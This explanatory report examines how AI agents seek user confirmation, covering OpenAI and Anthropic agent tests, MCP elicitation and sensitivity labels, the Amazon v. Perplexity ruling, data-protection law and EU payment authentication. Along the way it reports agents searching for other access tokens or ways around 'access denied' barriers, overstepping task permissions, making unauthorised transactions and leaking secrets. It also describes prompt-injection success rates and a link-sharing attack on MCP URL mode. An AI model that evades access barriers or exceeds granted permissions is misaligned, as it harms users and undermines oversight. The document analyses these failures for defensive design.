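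Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

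With automated review, the platform's owner decides much of what counts as dangerous. Anthropic supplies more than 20 default rules for what to block, and users can edit them. One rule covers an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did in Cursor. Claude Managed Agents has a similar optional setting, in which the developer's application cannot override a refusal.

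That setting can also let through calls it should block, because it treats any message the developer's application passes on as the user's as evidence of what the user wants. A customer writing to a shop's agent could claim that the shop has approved a refund, and the call might then go through. Anthropic advises developers to require approval for any tool they would not let such a customer use without review. It also recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

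Asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. In Yan's study, the automated reviewer cut the number of questions from 18 to 10, but participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, a slightly higher share than among people who saw every action. Eighteen questions may be too few to tire anyone, so asking fewer could help more over a full working day.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, so many actions no longer need a person's approval. For example, a programming agent can delete and rewrite copies of files in the sandbox without affecting the originals. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation.

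The traveller's agent needs that access because it cannot buy a ticket without contacting the airline. It can compare fares and draft an itinerary in a sandbox without asking her, but it has to ask before it spends the $1,200.

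## Browser agents and Amazon v. Perplexity: websites without a say

A browser agent can buy a plane ticket through the same website a human customer uses, without needing the airline's API. Its software takes a screenshot of the page, the model chooses where to click or what to type, the browser carries out that choice, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

When an agent uses an airline's website through a traveller's logged-in account, the airline loses most of the control that an API gives it. The agent has no access token whose scope would limit it, so it can do anything the traveller could do on the site, including cancelling next month's trip. The airline sees page requests from a logged-in customer and may have no sign that an agent is making them.

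Most websites also give the agent nothing like MCP's tool annotations. A button marked "Continue" may open another form on one site and charge a card on another, and the model has to judge from the page's appearance which will happen. The agent's developer therefore writes a general rule, such as "ask before any purchase", and the model decides at each click whether the rule applies.

An airline that dislikes this can add a step before payment, such as typing a code from the customer's phone. That would stop an agent without access to the phone, but people who book for themselves would have to type the code too.

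### What OpenAI's agents confirm, supervise and refuse

OpenAI launched a browser agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks the user before it finishes an action that affects the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or email account, Watch Mode requires the user to supervise and pauses the agent if she becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some tasks outright, including gambling, buying regulated goods and making transfers from financial accounts.

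OpenAI set these rules for all websites. A bank might be content for agents to move $50 between a customer's own accounts, and a clinic might want a confirmation before an agent fills in a form, but neither could change OpenAI's rules.

For its newer model, OpenAI puts the rules in a confirmation policy, which the model receives along with its other instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the policy specifies when the model must stop for approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain communications. OpenAI trained the model to follow the policy and monitors its actions separately, but the decision to ask still starts with the model, so if it doesn't recognise a click as a purchase, it won't ask the user.

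Developers building on OpenAI's models can set their own confirmation policies to suit "different levels of risk tolerance", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Two agents running the same model could therefore book flights on the same airline's website, with only one of them asking its user to confirm each booking.

### How often the agents ask

According to the 2025 system card, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it, about the same as OpenAI's two earlier browser agents. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. Among critical actions, the agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to who could edit a document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

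OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If a test has n cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). With 100 cases, the agent could be skipping up to about 3% of the questions.

The agent was less reliable at refusing. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, while one of its predecessors had refused 98%. So the agent sometimes agreed to carry out tasks that OpenAI had classed as too risky to allow even with confirmation.

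The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra measures bad outcomes rather than the number of questions the models asked. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It designed the tasks to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the models with and without the confirmation policy.

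| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did slightly better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, so training a more careful model helped about as much as giving the older one written rules. The policy didn't measurably reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because a leak can happen during a step that doesn't seem to need confirmation.

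Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions is consistent with the perfect score from 2025, because the newer tasks are deliberately hard and an agent can also ask about one item and then buy a similar one. Real shopping should produce fewer errors than these tasks. Neither test measures unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click could score very well on both, even though its user would soon stop reading the prompts.

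Agents also have less chance to ask for confirmation when the user is away. In late September, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run all the time on their own cloud computers and follow up on tasks by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and tightened it after human testers found weaknesses in how they sought approval and handled sensitive information.

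OpenAI tested whether a dot keeps the limits of one task separate from those of the next. The agent received a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one, and often had to infer from business records what each task allowed. With five tasks in between, it moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of samples, for instance by carrying information from one task to an unrelated one. With ten, it did so in 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. In another test, dots handled all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through. The agents seem to respect stated limits much better than ones they have to remember or work out, which is an argument for letting websites state theirs.

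### Permission files

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, to stay away from parts of a site. Owners can't use the file to set rules about clicking buttons.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar file for agents, agent-permissions.json. It is meant to let an airline allow agents to check seats but require human approval before they confirm or pay for a booking.

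Each rule in the file allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on a specified part of the page, and can attach conditions. One example in the paper lets agents click a "Post" button at most ten times an hour, and another requires a person's confirmation before an agent follows any link. A second part of the file contains broader instructions in ordinary language, for example that an agent must not send direct messages to users. The file can also direct agents to the site's API if it has one.

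The website classifies the action and the agent's software enforces the rule, much as with MCP tool annotations. When the model tries to click, ordinary code in the browser checks the file first and can block the click or ask the user. This works only for rules about particular parts of a page. Broader instructions go to the model as text, which it may not follow. Since a malicious site could use this text for prompt injection, Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat it as untrusted.

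The division makes it hard to base confirmation on price. A precise rule can cover the "Pay" button, but the button looks the same whether it charges $20 or $1,200. A rule that requires confirmation only above $100 would have to be an ordinary-language instruction, which the browser can't enforce mechanically. The airline could avoid this by giving the button a different label in the page's code when the fare is high and writing a rule for that label.

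Agents don't have to read the file. Marro and colleagues made this optional to keep the format simple, and they expect developers to comply so that websites don't block their agents. The airline would still need a way to tell compliant agents from others, and the file gives it no proof that a person confirmed the purchase.

OpenAI's tests give some reason to doubt that a model will respect a site's restrictions on its own. In one test, models met barriers such as an "access denied" message during office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards, so actual products should do this less often. But a browser that blocks the click would not rely on the model to hold back.

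Marro and colleagues built a Python library that lets agents apply the rules and a tool that writes the file for a website, both as reference versions to show that the idea works. They acknowledge that the idea's effect depends on agent developers and website owners adopting it.

### WebMCP: tools on the page

WebMCP, which has more powerful backers, lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser, so the agent can call a function instead of guessing where to click. Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*, describes it as joint work by Microsoft and Google at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards.

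A page can also use WebMCP to ask the user a question. MCPcat's *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction* explains how. An airline's page that offers a tool called "book_flight", for example, might use this method.

1. The agent calls the tool with a flight, a date and a cabin.
2. The browser runs the airline's code for that tool and gives it a way to request user interaction.
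3. The code makes the request, and the page shows the traveller "Business class, $1,200, non-refundable" with buttons to accept or cancel.
4. The agent waits until she answers.
5. The airline's code receives her answer and either makes the booking or drops it.

Here the airline decides which calls need confirmation and writes the question from its own data. It can easily base a rule on the price or refund terms. This is close to what CHEQ offers through an API, without a separate confirmation server.

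But the airline has to trust the browser. As with CHEQ, an agent that operates the browser could press the accept button itself unless something prevents it. The agent could also ignore "book_flight" and click through the normal booking form. To require confirmation there too, the airline would have to ask everyone for it or recognise the agent.

Few websites can rely on WebMCP yet. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) reported in June that Google had begun letting sites test it with visitors in Chrome 149. The specification, Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. Minutes from W3C (2026) show that by 20 August its architecture reviewers had discussed the proposal but not given their opinion. Their entry for it is labelled "Missing: Multi-stakeholder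 support", which suggests that other browser makers had not yet committed to it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to try to control a browser agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Comet's users wanted the assistant to do this, but Amazon did not.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. It complained that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, then resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.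 Amazon also argued that the system posed security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop.

Perplexity replied that its users were entitled to choose their own AI, and called the lawsuit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising income. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes its explanation that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

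On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Perplexity had probably broken the law because Amazon had not authorised its access, and that permission from Amazon's customers did not change this. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

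The order never took full effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended it a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals court asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own device. According to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*, the assistant sends screenshots from that device to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity probably did not break either law.

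They also found that the other considerations favoured Perplexity. An injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", they wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had supported Perplexity by joining a brief from the digital-rights group EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

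Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The August decision concerned only the temporary order, so the lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its case.

### What the ruling settles

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, overstates the ruling by writing that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The judges considered two laws about computer access, and Retail Insight Network reports that they limited their ruling to the evidence before them and left open whether an agent's maker could be liable on other grounds. They also didn't order Amazon to serve Comet, so Amazon can still try to block the agent by technical means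 if it can detect it.

The ruling may not cover every browser agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided the question "on the facts presented". ChatGPT agent used a remote browser, and each dot has a browser on its own cloud computer. Here, a machine that the user doesn't own contacts Amazon directly, so Amazon could argue that the agent's developer is the one accessing its site. Two agents making the same purchase for the same customer could therefore have different legal positions because their browsers run in different places.

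Access is also a separate question from confirmation. If a customer tells Comet to buy a $30 kettle and it orders a $300 coffee machine, the ruling treats her as the person who accessed Amazon, but it doesn't address whether Comet should have shown her the order first. A victory for Amazon wouldn't have settled that either, since Amazon was asking the court to keep the agent out, not to require it to confirm orders with the customer.

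For now, Perplexity decides when Comet asks for confirmation, and users decide whether to rely on it. Amazon can influence this only through its website. It could show a clear summary before payment or require a code for unusual orders, as long as it does the same for human shoppers.

### Security reasons and rival agents

Amazon has a real security interest in the agents that use its customers' accounts. A hijacked agent could order goods for a thief or reveal a customer's address, and the customer would complain to Amazon. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 prompt injections on OpenAI's models in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of dots, none of 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. Neither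 test covered Comet, but Gray Swan's results show that such attacks can still succeed against recent models.

Amazon, which sells advertising as well as goods, also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. Marro and colleagues expect many online shops to welcome agents, because an agent's recommendation can bring in buyers, but they point out that even a well-behaved agent can cost an advertising-funded site money.

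A simple model shows when exclusion pays. Let m be the shop's profit on an order, a the advertising income from a person who browses before buying, and k the expected cost of an agent's mistakes per order. If the shop blocks agents, a share s of their users will come back and buy for themselves, and the rest will go elsewhere. The shop gains from blocking if:

s × (m + a) > m − k

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose m is $3 and a is $1. If agents never make mistakes, the shop earns more by blocking them when more than 75% of their users come back. If 0.5% of agents' orders are wrong and each costs the shop $20 to fix, k is 10 cents and the threshold falls only to 72.5%.

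A shop that customers can hardly avoid would therefore block agents even if they were perfectly safe. A small shop that would lose half of its agent-using customers by blocking agents should let them in unless their mistakes cost it more than $1 per order. Amazon is probably closer to the first shop, so its wish to exclude Comet is weak evidence that Comet is dangerous. Perplexity's assurances are not much stronger evidence that Comet is safe, since the company has invested heavily in the browser.

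Amazon's security concerns would justify conditions on agents more easily than a ban. Amazon could ask agents to identify themselves, limit how fast they order, and require the customer's approval for expensive goods or a new delivery address. The security explanation would be more convincing if Amazon imposed the same conditions on its own shopping tools. A complete ban also stops careful agents, even from comparing prices, which is far less risky than buying.

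Identification is the hardest of these conditions to agree on, because Amazon could use information that identifies agents either to ask only them for confirmation or to block them. This gives a company like Perplexity a reason to make its agent look like Chrome. That reason would be weaker if large shops had to accept any agent that meets published conditions, but neither of the two laws in this case requires them to.

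## Private data: what is kept from the agent and who marks it

Asking a traveller to confirm a purchase lets her stop one she does not want, but it does not hide her card number from the agent or from the company that runs the agent's model.

An agent can receive private data from the user, such as a card number needed for a booking, or from an API, whose response may include the user's home address. A provider can collect the card number on its own web page so that the agent never handles it. An API's response is harder to protect because the agent often needs part of it to do its job.

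### A bank transfer without an account number

Privacy was one of the original aims of CHEQ, the protocol in which the resource provider holds a call until the user confirms it. In their July 2025 draft, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a user who types her account details into a chat with a banking agent, which discloses her account number to a language model. The model then makes up an account number, so her money goes to the wrong place and is lost.

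Their remedy is an operation that takes no such details.

1. The user asks for a transfer, and the agent calls "transfer funds" without an account number or an amount.
2. The bank moves no money yet. It answers with the web addresses that CHEQ uses for confirmation.
3. The user's browser opens the bank's own page, where she logs in and enters both accounts and the amount.
4. The bank makes the transfer, and the agent learns only that it happened.

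In this arrangement, the bank has to run the confirmation server itself, so the user can no longer use an independent one. The bank also never creates the signed description of the transaction that CHEQ normally uses, because that description would contain the account numbers. As a result, the only record of what the user entered is the bank's.

The model can't get an account number wrong if it never writes one, but this leaves most of the work to the user. If her agent has just read an invoice for $83.20, it cannot pass the figure on, so she has to copy it and may mistype it. The design also can't keep her account number from the agent if she types it in the chat before the agent makes the call.

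Rosenberg and colleagues let the resource service, here the bank, decide which APIs need private data. That is reasonable for account numbers, but many users wouldn't mind an agent seeing the amount. The bank could offer another operation that accepts an amount and the nickname of a saved payee, such as "sister". The agent could then fill in the transfer without seeing an account number, and the user would only have to confirm it. CHEQ lets users set their own confirmation rules on the provider's site, but the draft doesn't let them choose which data the agent may see.

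### What MCP bars from forms

The MCP specification partly determines which data is kept from the agent. A server can ask the user for input, which is called elicitation, in two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user fields to fill in and sends the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client opens a web page, and what the user enters there does not pass through the client.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* requires servers to use URL mode, not a form, to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. *Elicitation* defines sensitive information narrowly, as secrets and credentials that "grant access or authorize transactions". For ordinary contact details, the server may use a form or URL mode, and the user can decline to answer.

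The ban does not cover a diagnosis or a salary, because neither is a credential. It may not cover the number of the account receiving CHEQ's transfer either, since in many countries that number is useful only for paying money in. A bank that followed MCP's minimum could collect less data on its own page than Rosenberg and colleagues want.

The user can refuse a request for information but has little other control. The client must show her which server sent the request and let her change her answers before it sends them. If she is willing to give her date of birth to the server but not to the client, she can only refuse, because she cannot ask for a web page instead of the form. The ban on forms that ask for passwords also depends on servers obeying it, because the specification does not require clients to detect such forms.

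### Entering a card number on a web page

*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed URL mode in July 2025, and it entered the specification that November. Barbettini and Dawson feared that servers would otherwise collect API keys through ordinary forms. They also considered letting the client take payments itself, but that would have required every client's developer to meet the card industry's security rules.

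Suppose an agent tries to book a flight for a traveller who has no card on file.

1. The agent calls the booking tool.
2. The server answers that it needs input. It sends a short message, the address of a web page and usually the request state, which the client later returns.
3. The client shows her the full address and asks whether to open it.
4. If she agrees, the client opens the page in a browser window that neither the client nor the model can inspect.
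5. The server checks that she is the person whose agent made the call, and she enters her card number.
6. The client repeats the call with the request state. If she has finished, the server makes the booking. Otherwise it can ask again.

The client's report that the user accepted means only that she agreed to open the page. She may have closed it without typing anything. The server could originally notify the client when she had finished. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of that notice in July 2026, so a client now finds out by repeating the call.

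An MCP server can store a card number or key and use it in later calls without showing it to the agent. This keeps the credential secret but does not limit what the agent can do with it. If an MCP server had held PocketOS's Railway token, the agent could not have found the token in a file. The agent could still have deleted the database if the server had offered a tool for deleting volumes.

The user also has to trust whoever runs the server, and that may not be the company whose API the server calls. For example, a hobbyist could run a server that calls a hosting company's API and collect customers' API keys through a page on that server. The hobbyist would then hold the keys. A safer design sends customers to the hosting company's login page and gives the server a limited token through OAuth.

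### A genuine link opened by the wrong person

URL mode creates a link that an attacker can send to someone else. The specification describes an attack by one user, Alice, on another, Bob. Both have accounts on the same honest MCP server.

Alice's agent asks a server for something that requires access to an outside service, such as file storage. The server creates a link for authorising that access, and Alice persuades Bob to open it. Bob sees the storage company's real login page and approves the request, thinking he is connecting his own account. The server records the approval as Alice's and attaches Bob's token to her account, so her agent can read his files.

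Checking the web address would not have protected Bob, because every page was genuine. The server has to prevent the attack by checking that the person who opens the link is the one whose agent triggered it. For example, the link can lead first to the server's own page, which compares the login in the browser with the identity behind the agent's call. The server then sends the user on to the storage company only if the two match. The original proposal by Barbettini and Dawson also required an identity check, but its sample link goes straight to GitHub's authorisation page. The current specification recommends sending the user to the server's own page first.

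Fake pages are a separate danger. The client must not open a page without the user's consent, and it should highlight the page's domain and warn them about suspicious characters in the address. The server must not put personal information in the link or send a link that logs in whoever opens it. These rules improve on CHEQ, which has no such protection, but the user still has to notice that an address is wrong.

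It is also hard to guarantee that the browser window stays private. On an iPhone, the specification allows one of Apple's components for showing web pages but not another that would let the app inspect the page. A browser agent that takes screenshots of every page would see the card number as the traveller typed it, unless the developer made it stop for that page.

### When the client cannot open the page

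A server may use URL mode only with clients that have declared support for it. If a client declares support for elicitation without naming a mode, the server must assume it handles only forms. A server that then needs the user's password has to refuse the call or have her enter the password somewhere else. If the error message is unclear, she may paste the password into the chat, where the model can read it.

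The specification bases the choice between a form and a web page on how sensitive the data is, but a guide by the hosting company Vercel says that in released clients the choice depends on which of the two they support. Model Context Protocol's toolkit for the C# programming language lets developers use both, and Agent Client Protocol, another standard for communication between agents and clients, has copied the division.

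Some users switch off servers' questions. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's Codex CLI that rejects every elicitation request. The setting suits automated jobs with nobody present to answer, but a server that relies on elicitation to collect a credential will not get it.

### Data that comes back from the API

A bank can hide an account number from an agent during a transfer and then reveal it when the agent asks for recent transactions. CHEQ's confirmation of the transfer does not cover that later lookup. Approving a lookup may not help either, because a patient who lets her agent ask for a vaccination date may not know that the clinic will also return her psychiatric notes.

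The surest protection is to send the model less data, because it cannot leak what it has never received. The clinic could offer an operation that returns only the date of the last vaccination, and a service that checks customers' ages for a wine shop could return "over 18" instead of a date of birth. But the provider has to anticipate each question, and some questions need a lot of data. For example, an agent has to see all of a patient's medicines to check whether they interact.

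If the agent needs private data, someone can still limit where it goes next. That requires the client to know that an answer contains private data, but MCP's four existing tool annotations don't indicate this.

### The proposed sensitivity labels

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labels for this purpose in *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations* (SEP-1913). An SEP is a proposal to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's maintainers say the idea came from gaps that the two companies found while running MCP in live services. The labels would apply to the results a tool returns, so one result could be labeled sensitive and another from the same tool harmless.

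The trial code in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, distinguishes between health data, personal data, financial data and credentials. It can also record where data comes from and where it is going. The examples include a clinic's server with eight labelled tools and a test of leak prevention between several agents.

Suppose the clinic labels the psychiatric notes as health data. When the notes arrive, the client records that the session now contains health data. If the agent later tries to open an outside web page, the client can block the request or ask the patient first.

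Under SEP-1913, the sensitivity of a session can rise but not fall. This makes sense because the notes stay in the model's input after the agent moves to another task. But if the patient's agent reads her record in the morning and then makes 30 web requests in the same session, a client that asks about each request will show her 30 prompts, which cost $15 at the earlier figure of 50 cents per question. Doing the web research in a separate session would avoid most of the prompts.

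A false sensitivity label does less harm than a false read-only label in MCP, because a sensitivity label only makes the client more careful. If the clinic forgets the label, the patient is no worse off than she is today. The proposal's trust labels are easier to abuse, because an attacker's server could label its own planted instructions as trustworthy.

A label on the patient's notes is not enough, because the client must also decide which servers may receive them. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that MCP gives a client no way to tell which servers it may use "at what sensitivity". He ran into this problem when he wanted his company's agent to safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

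SEP-1913 is still not part of MCP. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists it as a draft and leaves open whether results should carry such labels at all. A late November copy of MCP's list of accepted and final proposals omits SEP-1913, although MCP's security group still lists it as a subject shared with the annotations group.

The next release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers stop reviewing proposals for it two and a half months earlier. MCP's November roadmap does not name sensitivity labels among its priorities, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer. MCP's *SEP Guidelines* normally require a working group to sponsor a proposal before formal review. The security and annotations groups are interest groups, which can discuss a proposal or start a working group but cannot sponsor a proposal.

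Even if the maintainers accept the labels, developers may not use them. MCP has labels for the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, but according to the roadmap, most implementers haven't adopted them, and the maintainers may drop them. A company that runs both the server and the client can already add its own sensitivity labels in MCP's field for extra metadata, but other companies' clients will ignore them.

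### The same address, two recipients

A provider that labels its data has to decide what is private before it knows what the agent will do with it. Helen Nissenbaum's theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) explains why this is difficult. In her view, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting, not that it is kept secret. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, including the purpose.

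| Data the agent holds | Recipient | Purpose | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | Courier | Returning a lost suitcase | Yes |
| Home address | Advertiser | Sending hotel offers | No |
| Vaccination date | Travel clinic | Planning the next dose | Yes |
| Vaccination date | Airline | Choosing a seat | No |

When a traveller's agent asks an airline for her address, the airline can label it "personal", but it doesn't know whether the agent will pass it to a courier delivering her suitcase or to an advertiser. The label would be the same in both cases, so the client can't use it to block only the advertiser. Blocking all personal data would leave the suitcase at the airport, and allowing it all would let the advertiser get her address.

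The airline could instead label the address "for delivery only". This would give the client more information, but the client would still have to determine whether the recipient is really delivering something, and an attacker's site could pose as a courier's. The client can check where the agent is about to send the address, and the traveller knows whether she has lost a suitcase. A good decision has to combine information from the airline, the client and the traveller.

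Credentials are an exception because the decision to withhold them seldom depends on the recipient or purpose. An agent hardly ever needs the model to read a password, so MCP's outright ban on asking for passwords in forms is much easier to defend than a similar ban on addresses would be.

The provider's knowledge is still needed. A traveller may not realise that a request for her frequent-flyer balance also returns her passport number. The airline knows this and can leave the number out or at least label it.

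The user also cannot consent on behalf of everyone whose data her agent sees. Suppose her sister has written to her in confidence about an illness, and the agent proposes mentioning it to a hotel when requesting a ground-floor room. The user can approve the message, but her sister may not want the hotel to know.

### How well agents keep secrets

If labels cannot settle every case in advance, the model has to decide some of them itself. *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 tasks in which several agents had to cooperate while each held private information. Even when explicitly instructed not to reveal it, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%. These tasks were unusually difficult because the private information was useful for reaching an agreement. Newer models have since replaced both.

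The figure was lower in OpenAI's workplace tests, at 4.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its confirmation policy. But OpenAI counted the cases in which a model sent data where it should not go, whereas *MAGPIE* measured the share of secrets that leaked, so comparing the two figures does not show how much models have improved.

A small risk in each task adds up. If an agent leaks data in a fraction q of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n tasks is:

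1 − (1 − q)^n

If the chance of a leak in each task (q) is 4.5%, the chance of at least one leak in 20 tasks is about 60%. Leaks should be less likely in ordinary office work than in OpenAI's tests, but an agent that runs all day still needs a lower error rate than one that a person uses occasionally, because it does more tasks.

Instructions also seem to work better in some situations than in others. OpenAI's dots respected explicit changes to their permissions, while the agents in *MAGPIE* often revealed information they had been told to keep private. This may be because revealing a secret helped the *MAGPIE* agents finish their task.

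### Who is responsible under data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives most of the legal duties to the controller, the party that determines why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. In its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, distinguishes the two by who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls them. The controller decides the essential points, such as which data to process, for how long, and who may have access.

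On this test, the airline is the controller of its booking records. A travel company that offers customers an agent is normally the controller of what that agent does with their data. The model's supplier can be a processor if it only follows the company's instructions. If the supplier also uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training new models, it becomes a controller for that use.

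A traveller who uses an agent to plan her own holiday is probably exempt from the GDPR, which does not apply to purely personal activities. The exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the agent. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of the European authorities said a company should not shift responsibility for compliance to users, for example through terms that make them responsible for what they type. Similarly, the United Kingdom regulator's *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026) says organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

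More than one party can therefore be responsible for the same address. When the airline sends it to a consumer agent, the airline may be the controller for disclosing it, and the agent's developer may be the controller for what happens to it next. If they decide together why and how to process the address, they may be joint controllers.

The GDPR also requires a controller to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. A clinic that returns a full medical record in answer to a question about one vaccination may break that rule even if it labels the record correctly. A developer that is a controller may also break it if its agent requests the whole record when it needs only the date. Both must follow the rule even if the patient has clicked "always allow".

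## Card and bank payments: the law sets when the customer must confirm

In the European Union (EU), lawmakers have decided which payment operations a person must confirm. An airline or an agent developer can ask for more confirmations, but neither can remove the one that the law requires the customer's bank to request.

*Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (European Parliament and Council, 2015), usually known as the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2, requires strong customer authentication. The customer must prove her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows (a PIN), something she has (her phone) and something she is (her fingerprint). Lawmakers had thieves with stolen card numbers in mind, but the same check can act as an out-of-band confirmation of an AI agent's purchase.

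### What the bank has to ask

The directive's *Article 97 Authentication* requires the check when a customer accesses her payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of payment fraud. Her payment service provider, normally the bank that issued her card or holds her account, must carry out the check.

For a remote payment, the bank must also tie the check to one amount and one payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. The European Commission's technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), give the details. Suppose an agent orders a €1,100 flight from a European airline with the traveller's card.

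1. The airline's payment company sends the amount and the airline's name to the traveller's bank.
2. The bank shows her both, usually in its app.
3. She approves with her fingerprint on a phone that she has registered with the bank.
4. The bank's system generates a code that works once, for €1,100 to that airline.
5. If the amount or the payee changes, the code becomes invalid.

Rich Authorization Requests can do something similar for any API that adopts them, but for payments the law requires the link. The model writes none of what the traveller sees in the bank's app, and it cannot answer for her unless it controls her phone. A bank that relies on customers' phones for confirmation must use separate secure environments inside them and check for altered software. One-time codes sent by text message protect her less, because an agent that can read her messages may be able to type the code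 into the airline's page.

The law only requires the bank to show the amount and the payee. If the agent has picked a flight on the wrong Saturday, the traveller still sees the right airline and a plausible price. The bank cannot show her the flight date because the airline doesn't normally send it.

The standards also let the customer approve several payments at once. The code then covers the total and the named payees, so an agent that has found a flight for €1,100, a hotel for €450 and a train for €50 could ask her once to approve €1,600 to three companies. This interrupts her less than three prompts would, but it works only if the agent has settled every price before it asks.

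EU law also prevents banks from blocking licensed outside companies the way Amazon tried to block Perplexity. A bank with online accounts must offer an interface through which these companies can start payments for its customers. If the bank builds a dedicated interface, it may not add obstacles such as extra checks of the consent a customer gave the outside company. The bank still authenticates the customer. An agent developer would need a licence, or a licensed partner, to use the interface.

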